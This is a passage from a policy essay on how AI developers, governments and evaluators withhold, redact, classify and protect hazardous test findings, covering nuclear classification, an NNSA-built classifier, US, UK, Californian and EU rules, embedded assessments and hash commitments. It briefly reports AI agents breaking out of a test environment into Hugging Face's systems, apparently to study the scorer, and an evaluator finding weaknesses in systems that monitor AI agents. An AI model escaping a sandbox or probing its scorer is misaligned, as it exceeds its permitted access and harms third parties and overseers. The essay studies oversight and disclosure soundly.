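Developers could also let outsiders examine the reasoning behind a risk estimate while withholding the most sensitive inputs. A risk model's structure shows how the steps towards a harm depend on one another, and its parameters are numbers such as the chance of completing each step. Participants in the workshop that Jackson and colleagues describe suggested that the structure is often more useful to share. The numbers may be more sensitive and are less likely to apply in another setting.

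An outsider can find serious mistakes in a risk model from its structure alone. Suppose a model has two steps, and an attacker has an independent 50% chance of completing each. The attacker's chance of success is 25% if both steps are needed and 75% if either is enough. A critic who sees how the developer combined the steps can challenge that choice without knowing either step's probability, but can't check it from the final figure alone.

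In biology, the structure may itself be hazardous. A complete list of steps in the right order makes up most of a threat model, and the Forum shares threat models only with trusted parties. In computer security, by contrast, defenders already use a public catalogue of attackers' methods, MITRE ATT&CK. Jackson and colleagues note that no equivalent exists for chemical, biological or nuclear risks. The workshop's participants also wanted to reserve some structural components for trusted technical bodies, so their proposal is less open than the slogan "structure before parameters" suggests.

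A developer could get much of the benefit of publishing its threat model by releasing an abstract version. It could disclose that the threat model has six steps, that all six are necessary, and that AI is expected to help with two of them, without naming any of the steps. Outsiders could then ask why the other four are unaffected, or whether an attacker who fails can try again. They couldn't check whether the developer had left out a step, so someone who knows the field would still need to see the full version.

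Participants also favoured giving recipients different amounts of detail, according to their security clearance or legal responsibilities. A health agency might need the expected number of cases, while a government laboratory might need the steps in the scenario. This is more flexible than a single trusted tier, and it limits what any one leak would reveal. But if no recipient has the whole risk model, nobody outside the company can check that its parts fit together, so at least one outside reviewer should probably see all of it.

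Even a willing developer may hesitate to reveal a dangerous scenario before there is a fix, because disclosure could lead to lawsuits or harm the developer's reputation. The workshop's participants suggested safe-harbour rules to protect people who disclose such risks in good faith. The protection should be strongest for reports to a trusted party who can act on them. If it also covered publication, companies would have less reason to check what an attacker could learn from an announcement.

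## What governments receive, classify and require to be disclosed

Much of what developers withhold from the public goes to governments, which have their own rules for keeping it secret. The US government has far more power over information about nuclear weapons than over information about biology. State and European rules now limit what AI developers can leave out of the documents they publish.

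### How a finding becomes classified

Most information is unclassified until an official classifies it. Under the 2009 US executive order on classification, an authorised official must conclude that releasing the information could damage national security, and be able to describe the damage. The order covers only information that the government owns, controls or produces, or that someone produces for it. So if a company tests its own model with its own money, officials generally can't classify the company's result, however alarming it is. They can classify their own analysis of that result, and the results of tests they run or commission.

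Nuclear weapons are an exception. The Department of Energy's *Restricted Data* gives the definition in the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, which covers all information about the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, regardless of who produced it. The federal rule on identifying such data, *10 C.F.R. Subpart B*, applies to anyone who might generate it, as well as to people with authorised access.

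Nuclear weapons design information is "born classified", meaning it is restricted from the moment someone produces it until officials release it. The U.S. Code's *Classification and declassification of Restricted Data* requires officials to release whatever can be published "without undue risk to the common defense and security" and to keep the rest under continuous review.

Courts have never settled how far the government can enforce this against a private citizen who used only public sources. In 1979 a federal judge temporarily stopped the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article about the hydrogen bomb, but the government dropped the case after similar information appeared elsewhere.

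The rule also creates a problem for people who test AI models. A tester without a security clearance who got accurate weapons design information out of a chatbot might be holding restricted data, even if the model pieced it together from public sources.

### The Nth Country Experiment

In 1964 the Lawrence Radiation Laboratory in California began an experiment to find out whether a country with no access to nuclear secrets could design a nuclear weapon. *1960s "Nth Country Experiment" Foreshadows Today's Concerns* (Burr, 2003) explains that the laboratory hired newly qualified physicists who knew nothing classified about the subject. It still gave them "Q" clearances for weapons design information, because the law would treat anything they worked out as secret and they would need clearance to know it.

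The National Security Archive (2025), which collects and publishes declassified records, has since obtained more of the file. Three physicists took part, though one left in 1966. They used public literature and unclassified technical support, and communicated with the supervising committee only in writing, because a committee member's expression might have told them they were on the right track. By the spring of 1967 they had a design that the laboratory considered credible. One of them recalled hearing that it would have made "a pretty impressive bang" if anyone had built it.

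The laboratory kept everything secret except that the physicists had used only unclassified sources and that they had succeeded. The physicists briefed the CIA, the State Department and other agencies, but attendees needed the right clearance, at least at the State Department.

Burr reports that the Department of Energy released part of the summary report in 1995, after a freedom-of-information request from the Archive. Reviewers had removed most of the design, the conclusions about whether it was practicable, and the entire bibliography, although every publication in it was public. Removing the bibliography was still reasonable, because the physicists had spent about three years working out which publications were useful, and a list of them would have saved another team much of that time.

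The two unclassified facts were enough to warn policymakers that keeping designs secret would not stop a determined country, and that controls on nuclear materials mattered more. They could also have encouraged such a country to try, and they left out an important qualification. When someone at a briefing asked whether any three physicists could have done it, the project's editor, James Frank, suggested not, because these three were in the top quarter of American physicists with doctorates. His answer would have made the result less encouraging to an attacker, but he gave it in a classified briefing that the public could read only decades later. An AI evaluator who publishes only a headline result can also leave out qualifications that would make it less encouraging to attackers.

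The record also includes a redaction that was probably excessive. The summary report gives the physicists' reasons for choosing one general type of design over another, but reviewers seem to have removed a discussion of the same choice from a second report, about the briefings. The Archive has appealed, arguing that the department may have withheld information it had already released. It could argue this only because it had two documents about the same work, and someone with a single redacted report usually has nothing to compare it with.

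Even getting a document reviewed can take years. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Department of Energy responsible for nuclear weapons, told one requester that it had found his Nth Country document, but that its declassification review would not finish for "quite a long time", according to correspondence on MuckRock, a website for public records requests. The agency suggested the public summary instead.

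### A classifier built from secret expertise

The NNSA has also let a company use some of its knowledge without revealing the most sensitive parts. In April 2024 it began working with Anthropic to test whether Claude could help someone develop nuclear weapons. Axios reported in *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) that Anthropic would not disclose the findings because they were sensitive, but planned to share them with scientific laboratories and other organisations.

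According to Anthropic, NNSA staff tested Claude models in a secure environment for a year and then drew up a list of signs that a conversation might be about developing weapons rather than nuclear energy, medicine or policy. They wrote the list at a classification level that allowed Anthropic's team to see it. Anthropic used the list to build a classifier, announced in August 2025, that labels conversations as concerning or harmless.

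The NNSA had to protect its secrets and Anthropic its users' privacy, so neither could share the obvious test material. Anthropic instead used example prompts from the NNSA to generate more than 300 artificial prompts, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. It ran them through the classifier and sent the results to the NNSA, which checked the labels. They then refined the classifier and repeated the process.

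The classifier caught 94.8% of the concerning prompts and flagged none of the harmless ones, and 96.2% of its labels were right overall. These figures reveal something Anthropic didn't state. If $h$ is the share of prompts that were concerning, then

$$1 - h \times (1 - 0.948) = 0.962$$

which makes $h$ about 73%. So only about 80 of the 300 or so prompts were harmless. A classifier that wrongly flagged as many as 4% of harmless conversations could still get through 80 without a mistake.

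In real use, harmless conversations are far more common than concerning ones, so even a low error rate can produce many false warnings. Suppose that one in 1,000 conversations about nuclear topics is concerning, and that the classifier catches about 95% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. In 100,000 conversations, it would flag about 95 concerning ones and 999 harmless ones, so more than 90% of its warnings would be false. Anthropic found that the classifier flagged some conversations about news from the Middle East. A second system, which reviews several flagged conversations together, correctly identified them as harmless.

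Anthropic published enough for a reader to do this arithmetic, but not the list of signs or the prompts. The NNSA's involvement provides some independent assurance, because the agency supplied the list, the example prompts and the final judgement on the labels. But this also means the test mainly shows that the classifier agrees with the NNSA, and it wouldn't reveal a kind of dangerous question that the agency had overlooked. Another government laboratory could check for that by writing its own prompts without seeing the list.

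### Why biology has no equivalent category

According to an old history of classification on the Federation of American Scientists website, the Atomic Energy Acts of 1946 and 1954 were the only US statutes to have set up a programme for restricting information. Congress hasn't created a "born classified" category for biology since that history was written.

Part of the reason is historical. The 1946 act continued the strict controls of the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs, so the government already held most of what it wanted to protect. Universities, hospitals and companies have produced most biological knowledge and have routinely published it. Since 1985, US policy has been to leave fundamental research unrestricted as far as possible and to classify it when control is necessary.

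The government can classify biological work that it does or pays for. It also regulates who may possess certain pathogens, attaches conditions to research grants and restricts some exports of technical information. Li and colleagues had lawyers check their WMDP benchmark because of these export restrictions. But a private AI developer that discovers a hazardous biological fact usually has no general legal duty to keep it secret. Voluntary agreements like the Frontier Model Forum's tiers partly fill this gap.

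A biological version of the nuclear law would be hard to write. Few civilians need to know how to design a bomb, but people who make vaccines need much of the same knowledge as people who might misuse a virus. A definition broad enough to cover the dangerous material would probably also cover much ordinary medical research, and researchers would need clearances to discuss it. That would make mistakes like the one about toxin H even harder to find.

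There is still a serious argument for a limited legal duty to secure a few kinds of document, such as answer keys on hazardous topics and complete threat models. Burr calls access to plutonium or enriched uranium the biggest barrier to a nuclear weapon, so a leaked design is not enough to make one. Biology has no single material that is as hard to get, so protection depends more on keeping knowledge secure. Such a duty would address this need without restricting a whole science.

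### The American testing framework of 2026

The Biden administration created a small institute in the Commerce Department to test AI models before their release (Sanger, 2026, *Trump's AI safety pact revives Biden-era model*). Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, set up a voluntary arrangement under which developers of the most capable models can give the government access up to 30 days before release. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) notes that the order expressly disclaims any intention to create a mandatory licence or permit.

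The order is mainly about cybersecurity. JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models* quotes its call for a "classified benchmarking process" to assess models' advanced cyber capabilities, which will help determine which models the arrangement covers. According to Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), the National Security Agency runs the benchmarks. NTD's *Trump Signs AI ‘Cyber Defense’ Executive Order* (2026) quotes a clause that protects the companies' secrets by making the government's access subject to confidentiality and nondisclosure requirements.

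The administration finished the detailed framework by its 1 August deadline but didn't publish it. Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the White House would not disclose what was in it, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. Wang (2026) noted in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* that the measures used in the tests were also secret.

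In September, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the framework was still confidential. Neither the government nor the companies have to publish the results of a review, or even reveal that one took place. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, volunteered that the company had submitted its Astra model and called the process "productive", but he did not say how the model performed.

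The Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, wrote to the White House to demand the framework's release. The group's Tim Harper told CBS that the public has a right to know how the government interprets the law. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) attributes the demand for publication to a coalition of groups on the left and the right. Developers of open-source models had mostly been left out of a preview of the framework, so the largest companies knew rules that many of their competitors didn't. The framework does not appear to have been made public since.

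There are good reasons to keep the benchmark secret. A realistic test of hacking ability may contain weaknesses in real software, and a developer who knew the questions could train a model to pass. Keeping the rest of the framework secret is harder to defend, because an attacker would gain little from knowing which models qualify, how long a review lasts, who sees the results or what happens when a model does badly. Companies might refuse to join a voluntary scheme that publishes their results, but that is a reason to withhold only the results.

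The administration has since added a second voluntary arrangement, an accord that Trump and six AI companies signed on 29 September. The National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord* explains that it calls for internal controls, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor and oversight by a committee of the board. The accord has no penalties and doesn't name the auditors. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reported in December that the companies had agreed to hire auditors by the end of the year. The audits could catch a misleading public statement, but oversight goes no higher than the company's board, and none of the four layers requires a public report.

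### What the British institute publishes

The UK AI Security Institute also tests models by agreement with their developers. Sanger calls it far larger and more powerful than its American counterpart, which he describes as a "bit player" in current debates. The UK institute has also been more open, publishing research and selected test results and releasing its main testing software for anyone to use. But it has generally kept the details of its most sensitive tests confidential, partly so that developers can't prepare for them.

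The institute receives much more than it publishes. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes how the company gave British and American government testers versions of its models without safeguards, information about known weaknesses, and the scores its classifiers assigned as the testers worked. Testers could use the scores to see how close an attack came to succeeding and adjust the next attempt. The scores would be just as useful to a criminal, which is a clear reason to keep them private.

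It is less clear why the institute didn't name the five models in its 2024 results. Anonymity may have made developers more willing to cooperate, and it would have protected any model with an unfixed weakness. But it also spared developers embarrassment, and readers couldn't tell which reason mattered most.

The British approach has an advantage over the American framework because outsiders can examine the published methods and argue with the conclusions, but they still can't tell whether the published results are typical. A list of every completed test, with a reason for each unpublished result, would show how selective the institute has been without revealing those results.

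### Redaction under state and European rules

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and a report with each new frontier model. They may redact information where necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe in the published document what kind of information they removed and why, as far as the reason for secrecy allows, and keep the unredacted information for five years.

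New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version that legislators passed in 2025 would have allowed "appropriate redactions" to a published safety protocol, and required developers to keep the full version for as long as the model was in use and for five years afterwards. It would have let the attorney general see the protocol with only the redactions that federal law required. Amendments in 2026 brought the act much closer to California's law, so developers can probably use largely the same approach in both states.

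The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but signing it is a recognised way for developers to show they comply with the AI Act. Signatories give the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, their safety framework and a report on each model. They can't redact these documents unless national security law requires it, and they keep the supporting records for at least ten years.

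The European public gets much less. Signatories publish only summaries, and only when needed to assess or reduce large-scale risks. They may remove anything that would weaken their safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information, and the code doesn't require them to mark or explain each gap. Readers of a Californian report should therefore have a better idea of what was removed, although European officials should know more about the removed content itself.

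The exemptions for "trade secrets" and "sensitive commercial information" are the weakest parts of these rules. A developer can easily argue that a bad test result is commercially sensitive because customers might leave if they saw it. Public safety is a narrower reason for withholding information, since the developer has to explain how someone could misuse it.

### Evaluators inside the company

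An outside evaluator can judge redactions much better after seeing the original evidence. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) proposes giving independent evaluators access to a developer's systems, staff and documents similar to what its employees have, usually in its offices. They could ask for other documents and question staff, unlike someone who attests to a file the developer chose to send.

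In one early example, in March 2026, a staff member of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks testing the systems that Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents and found several previously unknown weaknesses. Anthropic fixed one within 24 hours. In a second example, that summer, METR and Redwood Research, another research group, spent six days at OpenAI after its agents broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The two groups had planned to stay for two days, but OpenAI agreed to more visits so that they could deal with problems in earlier drafts of their report.

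Charnock and colleagues describe four levels of public disclosure. The evaluators could publish nothing, or only a statement that an assessment took place, though people may wrongly assume from this that the assessment found no problems. A summary report adds the main findings, the access the evaluators had, the limits of their work and their recommendations. A detailed report also includes the methods and evidence, so readers can judge whether the conclusions follow. But it takes longer to check for hazardous information and is more likely to expose a weakness.

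The paper recommends detailed reports at least every three months. The developer would have limited time to correct mistakes and ask for redactions, but the evaluators would keep editorial control and state whether any redaction is material to their conclusions. For example, if a report concluded that a monitoring system is unreliable and the developer removed the technical explanation, the evaluators could write that the missing passage supports their conclusion and doesn't change it. If the developer removed the failure rate, the evaluators could warn readers that the report now makes the system look better than it is.

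The early assessments fell short of this. METR and Redwood explained the significance of the redactions in their OpenAI report, but OpenAI had the right to remove any non-public information beyond an agreed description of the work. METR also published a wider report covering Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, without needing their approval. METR noted there that some supporting context was missing but didn't mark each omission.

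Amodei, of Anthropic, has proposed letting developers redact information that is sensitive for security or commercial reasons, legally privileged, or confidential to a third party, but not findings that are merely unfavourable. The rule is sensible, but a finding can be both unfavourable and commercially sensitive, so it matters who decides when developers and evaluators disagree. Charnock and colleagues are right to want evaluators to keep that power.

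They also discuss an exit clause that would let a developer block a report completely while still disclosing the purpose and dates of the assessment. The clause might persuade a reluctant company to take part, but it would also let the company suppress the findings the public most needs. Their final recommendations don't include it.

### Catching a dishonest redaction

Suppose a safeguard fails 40 of a developer's 100 tests. The developer has a good reason to withhold the method that defeated the safeguard, but it also removes the failure count, which is merely embarrassing, and claims that the whole passage is hazardous. Whether anyone finds out depends on where the passage appears.

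| Arrangement | Would readers know something is missing? | Who outside the company could compare it with the original? |
|---|---|---|
| US testing framework | No, because nobody has to publish anything | Government testers, if the developer submitted the model and the evidence |
| UK institute's tests | Only if the institute mentions it | The institute, if it ran the test or received the results |
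| SB 53 | Yes, with a general reason | Nobody routinely |
| EU code | Not necessarily | The AI Office |
| Embedded assessment, as Charnock and colleagues recommend | Yes, if it affects the conclusions | The evaluators |

The table omits nuclear classification because officials, not the developer, decide what to remove. An outsider can request the document and appeal the redactions, but the Nth Country case suggests this can take decades and may work only if officials contradict themselves.

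In California, a reader would see that the developer had removed some test results for reasons of public safety. The stated reason would be the same whether the developer had removed only the test method or the numerical result too. The reader could complain to the state's attorney general, who enforces the law, or an employee could report the problem. If neither did, the developer could keep the original for five years without anyone checking it.

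Regular spot checks would make that record much more useful. Suppose a developer makes 50 redactions in a year and five are dishonest. An inspector who compared ten randomly chosen redactions with the original text would have about a 69% chance of picking at least one of the dishonest ones. The inspector would also have to recognise it as dishonest, which might require a biologist or a security specialist. Even so, checking ten passages would take perhaps a few days.

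European officials already have the full report, so they could catch the missing number without asking the developer for anything. The public would benefit only if the officials acted, for example by telling the developer to correct its summary. If they kept quiet, readers wouldn't know that the summary was misleading or that anyone had noticed.

An embedded evaluator is the most likely to notice a problem and the best placed to warn readers, provided the developer can't redact the warning too. The evaluator must also be willing to displease the developer. Charnock and colleagues therefore want evaluators to avoid significant commercial ties with the developers they assess, and suggest waiting periods before an evaluator can take a job with one. If the developer ignores a serious concern, the evaluators could take it to the board and, in exceptional cases, to a government body, with a largely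 unredacted report.

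## How withheld findings and test materials are protected

Nobody can check a redaction without the original, so someone has to keep it for five years under California's law and at least ten under the European code. The file could help someone build a weapon, so it has to be protected for all that time, even though the people who wrote it may leave well before the end.

### How material gets out

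Besides being stolen, hazardous files can be disclosed by people who have permission to read them, released under public-records laws, or swept into the data that developers collect to train new models.

| Route | How it might happen | Main safeguard | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft | An intruder gets into a shared drive that holds answer keys | Storage separate from email and everyday files | The computer on which people read the files may be insecure |
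| Insiders | A grader copies transcripts before leaving | Access only for people who need it, and a log of who opened what | A log usually reveals the copying only afterwards |
| Careless forwarding | A reviewer attaches the full report instead of the redacted one | Letting people read files on the owner's system instead of sending copies | Readers can photograph the screen or repeat what they saw |
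| Freedom-of-information requests | A journalist asks a public university for its correspondence about a test | Deciding beforehand what a public body will receive | An official who doesn't know the subject may release too much |
| Training data | Someone posts test questions online and a developer's software collects them | A marker string in every file | People copy a question without the marker |

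Freedom-of-information laws usually exempt classified information and trade secrets, but a hazardous biological finding may be neither. A developer that only wants a government laboratory's opinion on a finding could let the laboratory's staff read it on the developer's own system. The laboratory would then have no copy to release, though a request might still cover notes its staff took.

A marker string is a long, unique sequence of characters that evaluators put in every file of a test. Developers can search their training data for it and remove any document that contains it. Evaluators can also ask a finished model to complete the string. If it can, its training data almost certainly contained the marker. The marker protects a test only if developers filter for it. It also doesn't hide the files, and anyone who knows the string can search the web for leaked copies, so evaluators should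 run that search themselves.

In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) describe a mild case of an Anthropic model answering from memory. When they asked the model to attack known flaws in Linux, it occasionally referred to published walkthroughs, so they concentrated on flaws that nobody had found before. Biology evaluators can't switch to new questions so easily, and a leaked answer key would also teach the model the hazardous answers.

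In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face while they were being tested. According to METR, they apparently did this because they were interested in how the test's scorer worked. Evaluators therefore now have to protect their materials from the systems they are testing as well as from people.

### Fewer copies, for less time

Every trusted party who receives a file creates another place from which it can leak. Suppose each person with a copy has an independent 1% chance of leaking it in any year. If 30 reviewers keep their copies for five years, the chance of at least one leak is

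$$1 - 0.99^{30 \times 5} \approx 78\%$$

Suppose each copy of the withheld material independently has a 1% chance of leaking each year. If 30 people keep copies for five years, the chance of at least one leak is about 78%. If all 30 delete their copies after a year, it falls to about 26%. If only five people have copies but keep them for all five years, it is about 22%. Whatever the yearly chance, the overall risk depends on the number of copies multiplied by the number of years they are kept. An organisation that needs many reviewers can therefore offset the added risk by setting earlier deletion dates.

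The legal requirements to keep records apply to the developer, so copies lent to graders and reviewers can usually go as soon as their work is finished. The developer can then concentrate on protecting one master copy, preferably on a computer with no internet connection. It should store the answer key separately from the questions, because a thief who gets only one of them gains less. Deletion also has to cover automatic backups, which people tend to forget. (Governments already have secure rooms and cleared staff for classified files, but most evaluators have neither.)

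The owner of a file can't easily check how recipients store it. NIH, the US medical research agency, has a similar problem with sensitive research data, so it requires scientists who use the data to attest that their institutions comply with a US security standard. Scientists abroad who can't attest to that standard can attest to an equivalent international one. Evaluators could require the same of anyone who receives an answer key. That would at least exclude recipients with no security policy, but a biologist may know little about how her university runs its servers.

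### How IBBIS controls access to a sensitive study

A more elaborate system protects the data and code from a Microsoft-led study, published in *Science* in October 2025, that found a weakness in the software DNA-synthesis companies use to screen orders. According to Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology*, the researchers followed the computer-security practice of keeping a new flaw secret until a fix is in use. They worked confidentially with the companies and others for ten months to find the weaknesses and develop fixes, and published only after the companies had widely adopted the fixes.

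The team still had to decide what to publish. The Tech's *Preventing the next bioweapon* (2025) reports that *Science* rejected the first version because it was too vague to reproduce. Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, wasn't surprised, since the team wanted to prevent the wrong people from reproducing the work. The government agencies and biosecurity specialists the team consulted disagreed about how much to release, and some wanted full transparency.

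The solution was to publish the paper and give the sensitive material to the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit. A researcher who wants the material applies to IBBIS and states who they are, where they work and what they intend to do. A committee of biosecurity experts then decides whether the applicant is a legitimate scientist doing relevant research. Successful applicants sign a tailored agreement with non-disclosure terms before they receive anything.

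The material falls into several tiers by hazard, from low-risk summaries through sensitive technical data to the most critical software. Separating data from software makes sense because a dataset covers a fixed set of cases, while someone with working software can apply it to new ones. A scientist who wants to check the paper's statistics may need only the data.

How well the tiers work depends on how well people sort material into them. James Diggans, who contributed to the study, told a National Academies workshop that the field needs "more formal norms" for deciding what counts as a significant information hazard. He also wanted a shared vocabulary, so that people who disagree "don't talk past each other". Without one, two committees could easily put the same file in different tiers.

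Microsoft says the scheme allows for declassification when the risks subside, but it doesn't say who decides or what evidence they would need. It would be reasonable to declassify once all the main screening companies have installed the fix and tests show it still works against newer AI tools, or once somebody else has published the same information. The risk could also grow, as it did with the smallpox genome. IBBIS could then refuse new applications, but it would have to rely on earlier recipients to delete what they already had.

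Microsoft gave IBBIS an endowment to run the scheme permanently, and another trusted organisation can take over if IBBIS closes. This permanence is one of the best features of the design, because a hazard can easily outlast a three-year grant. However, a scientist who suspects the study is wrong must apply to a body that Microsoft funded. An endowment still gives the donor less influence than annual payments would, because the donor can't threaten to stop paying.

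Microsoft believes this is the first time a leading journal has formally endorsed tiered access as a way to handle an information hazard. Jaime Yassif of NTI wants a similar system for biological data, with security matched to each tier's risk. AI evaluators could use tiered access for transcripts and answer keys, but would probably find it harder to fund, because few have Microsoft's budget and evaluators produce new material with every model.

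### Proving that a secret document exists

A developer that withholds a report can publish a hash commitment, which will let it prove later that it already had the report and hasn't changed it. A hash function is a public formula that turns a file of any length into a short code. Changing a single comma produces a completely different code, and nobody knows a practical way to work backwards from the code to the file, or to write a second file with the same code. The developer publishes

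$$c = H(r, d)$$

where $H$ is the hash function, $d$ is the secret document and $r$ is a long random number that also stays secret. Later, the developer releases $d$ and $r$, and anyone can calculate the code again to see whether it matches.

The random number prevents guessing. Suppose the secret document contains only the sentence "The model answered 45 of 50 questions correctly." A reader who guessed the wording could calculate the code for all 51 possible scores in less than a second and see which matched. If the developer adds a random number 128 binary digits long, the reader would have to try about $3.4 \times 10^{38}$ numbers for each score, which no computer could do.

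Anthropic began using hash commitments for computer vulnerabilities in April 2026, when it announced Mythos Preview. Over 99% of the flaws the model had found were still unpatched, so Carlini and colleagues described several only in general terms and acknowledged that this made some of their claims hard to verify. They published a hash for each vulnerability or attack they had mentioned, and promised to release the underlying document within 135 days of reporting the flaw to whoever could fix it.

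The company has since turned this into a public ledger, which had 7,349 entries on 2 November. According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), an entry at first shows only the code and a date. Once Anthropic has reported the flaw to the software's maintainers, it adds how severe the flaw is and when the model discovered it. It names the software and the type of flaw only after the time allowed for a fix has run out. Anthropic also specifies the exact format of the underlying document, since an extra space would change the code.

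The fields Anthropic lists for this document don't include a random number. The omission matters less than it would for a test score, because nobody is likely to guess a full technical description word for word.

A commitment does not show that a report is true, because a false report produces an equally valid code. Carlini and colleagues point out that, for all a reader knows, the files behind their codes "could be empty". Even after a file is released, a matching code shows only that the publisher had that exact file when the code appeared. A valid code also does not rule out duplicates. Some totals on Anthropic's page were lower in November than in October because the company had realised that many of the flaws it had reported duplicated others on its list.

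Anthropic (2026) warns that the "date committed" in its ledger comes from its own records and may be earlier than the date it calculated or first listed the code. Outsiders can rely only on the date an independent party saved a copy of the page.

A dishonest publisher could also commit to two contradictory reports, one calling a model safe and the other dangerous, and later release whichever looked better. Anthropic's rule that it never removes a code from the ledger helps because the unopened commitment would stay visible. The publisher must also open its commitments on time. VulnCheck, a security company, called the ledger a meaningful first step but said the real test would come when 168 findings reached their 90-day deadline. Someone who saves each update of the ledger can roughly check the timing, because an entry's status changes after Anthropic reports the flaw.

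AI evaluators could use the same method to show that they didn't adjust a test's answer key to suit the result, by publishing a code for the key before the test. If a developer publishes a code for its full report, a reviewer can confirm in her attestation that she read that version and not one the developer edited for her. The public never has to see the report, which is important in biology, where a hazardous fact may never become safe to release. The developer could also publish a separate code for each section and reveal only the harmless sections.

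However, nobody can check the code once the developer has destroyed the document or the random number, so it makes sense to commit only to documents that somebody will keep anyway.

### Giving evaluators deep access to a model

When outside evaluators test an unreleased model, the developer wants to protect the model and its safeguards, and the evaluators may have a private set of questions to protect, such as the Virology Capabilities Test. Charnock and colleagues focus on the developer's side and describe three levels of access.

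| Access | What evaluators can do | What might leak |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Ask questions and read the answers, sometimes with the safeguards off | Harmful answers and ways around the safeguards |
| Grey-box | Also see some internal values, such as the probability of each possible next word, and train the model further on their own data | Clues to the model's size and design, and training data that makes it more dangerous |
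| White-box | See and change the model's internal workings | Possibly enough to reconstruct parts of the model |

White-box access probably gives the most accurate results and carries the greatest security risk. Charnock and colleagues reported in January 2026 that outside evaluators had not yet tried it on a proprietary model.

A developer can reduce the risk by keeping the model on its own servers and letting evaluators work through an interface, or by having them come to its offices. In other industries, companies escort visiting auditors, make them read sensitive documents in a particular room, and ban wireless connections on their devices. For its own test reports, the developer can redact passages that aren't central to the result, or show the riskiest reports only to evaluators with strong security.

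The developer can also answer a question without handing over documents. OpenAI once gave METR a statement that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results. Someone who stole that statement would learn almost nothing from it, but METR had to trust that it was accurate.

When the model stays on the developer's servers, the evaluators' private questions must pass through the developer's computers. A contract can forbid the developer to store the questions or train on them, but the evaluators would struggle to tell whether the developer had complied. Secure enclaves, which are sealed-off parts of a computer, could in principle run the test without either side seeing the other's secrets. Charnock and colleagues expect such tools to need more development before they work reliably at this scale. Enclaves also require everyone involved to be online at the same time.

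An account that expires after a few days limits what a careless or dishonest evaluator can do, but it also leaves less time to discover what the model is capable of. Two outside groups had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, whereas under the European code, at least 20 working days is appropriate for most tests. The developer should agree on a testing plan before setting the expiry date, so that the time limit doesn't compromise the evaluation.

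Some risks are hard to control with any of these measures. For example, evaluators who work for several companies may unintentionally carry knowledge from one to another, and no log will record it. The precautions also take up the time of staff who may have little experience with them. Charnock and colleagues suggest that companies appoint one person to coordinate the visit, and use shared standards so that they don't have to negotiate every detail again.

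They conclude that developers could already offer something close to grey-box access without significant security risks. That seems right for commercial secrets, since other industries have used similar precautions for years. It is less certain for hazardous content, because a non-disclosure agreement works mainly by threatening to punish people after they break it. A company can sue over a stolen trade secret and perhaps recover some of its losses, but legal action cannot remove people's knowledge of how to carry out an attack.

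### When control slows defenders

Anthropic's Project Glasswing gives selected companies access to Mythos Preview so that they can find flaws in important software. These partners originally had to keep their findings within the programme, but in May 2026, Quartz (2026) reported that Anthropic would let them share findings with regulators, industry bodies and the public, under the usual norms of responsible disclosure. The original restriction made accidental leaks less likely, but thousands of other organisations may use the same software, and they can't protect themselves from a flaw until somebody tells them about it.

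Limiting access to a few trusted people also slows the work. By 2 November, Anthropic's models had found 37,966 possible vulnerabilities, and the six outside security firms it employs had reviewed about one in six. Anthropic says that human review is the step that limits its speed, and that it and its partners have confirmed many flaws they haven't yet had time to report. Adding reviewers would speed this up, but more people would then know about unpatched flaws.

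Nearly two-thirds of the 5,087 flaws that Anthropic had reported went straight to the maintainers without an outside check, in some cases because the maintainers had asked for unchecked findings, accepting some false alarms to get earlier warnings. This is a sensible exception to tight control, because the maintainers can fix the flaws and already have the code that contains them. Anthropic knew of fixes for only 629 of the reported flaws, so most of the details still had to stay secret.

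In biology, delay would do the most harm during an outbreak, when a public health laboratory might need restricted data within hours and an expert committee might take weeks to approve its application. An organisation like IBBIS could approve a few laboratories in advance, let them open the files as soon as a health authority declares an emergency, and review afterwards what they looked at. Before an emergency, the laboratories would need only locked accounts, not copies of the files.
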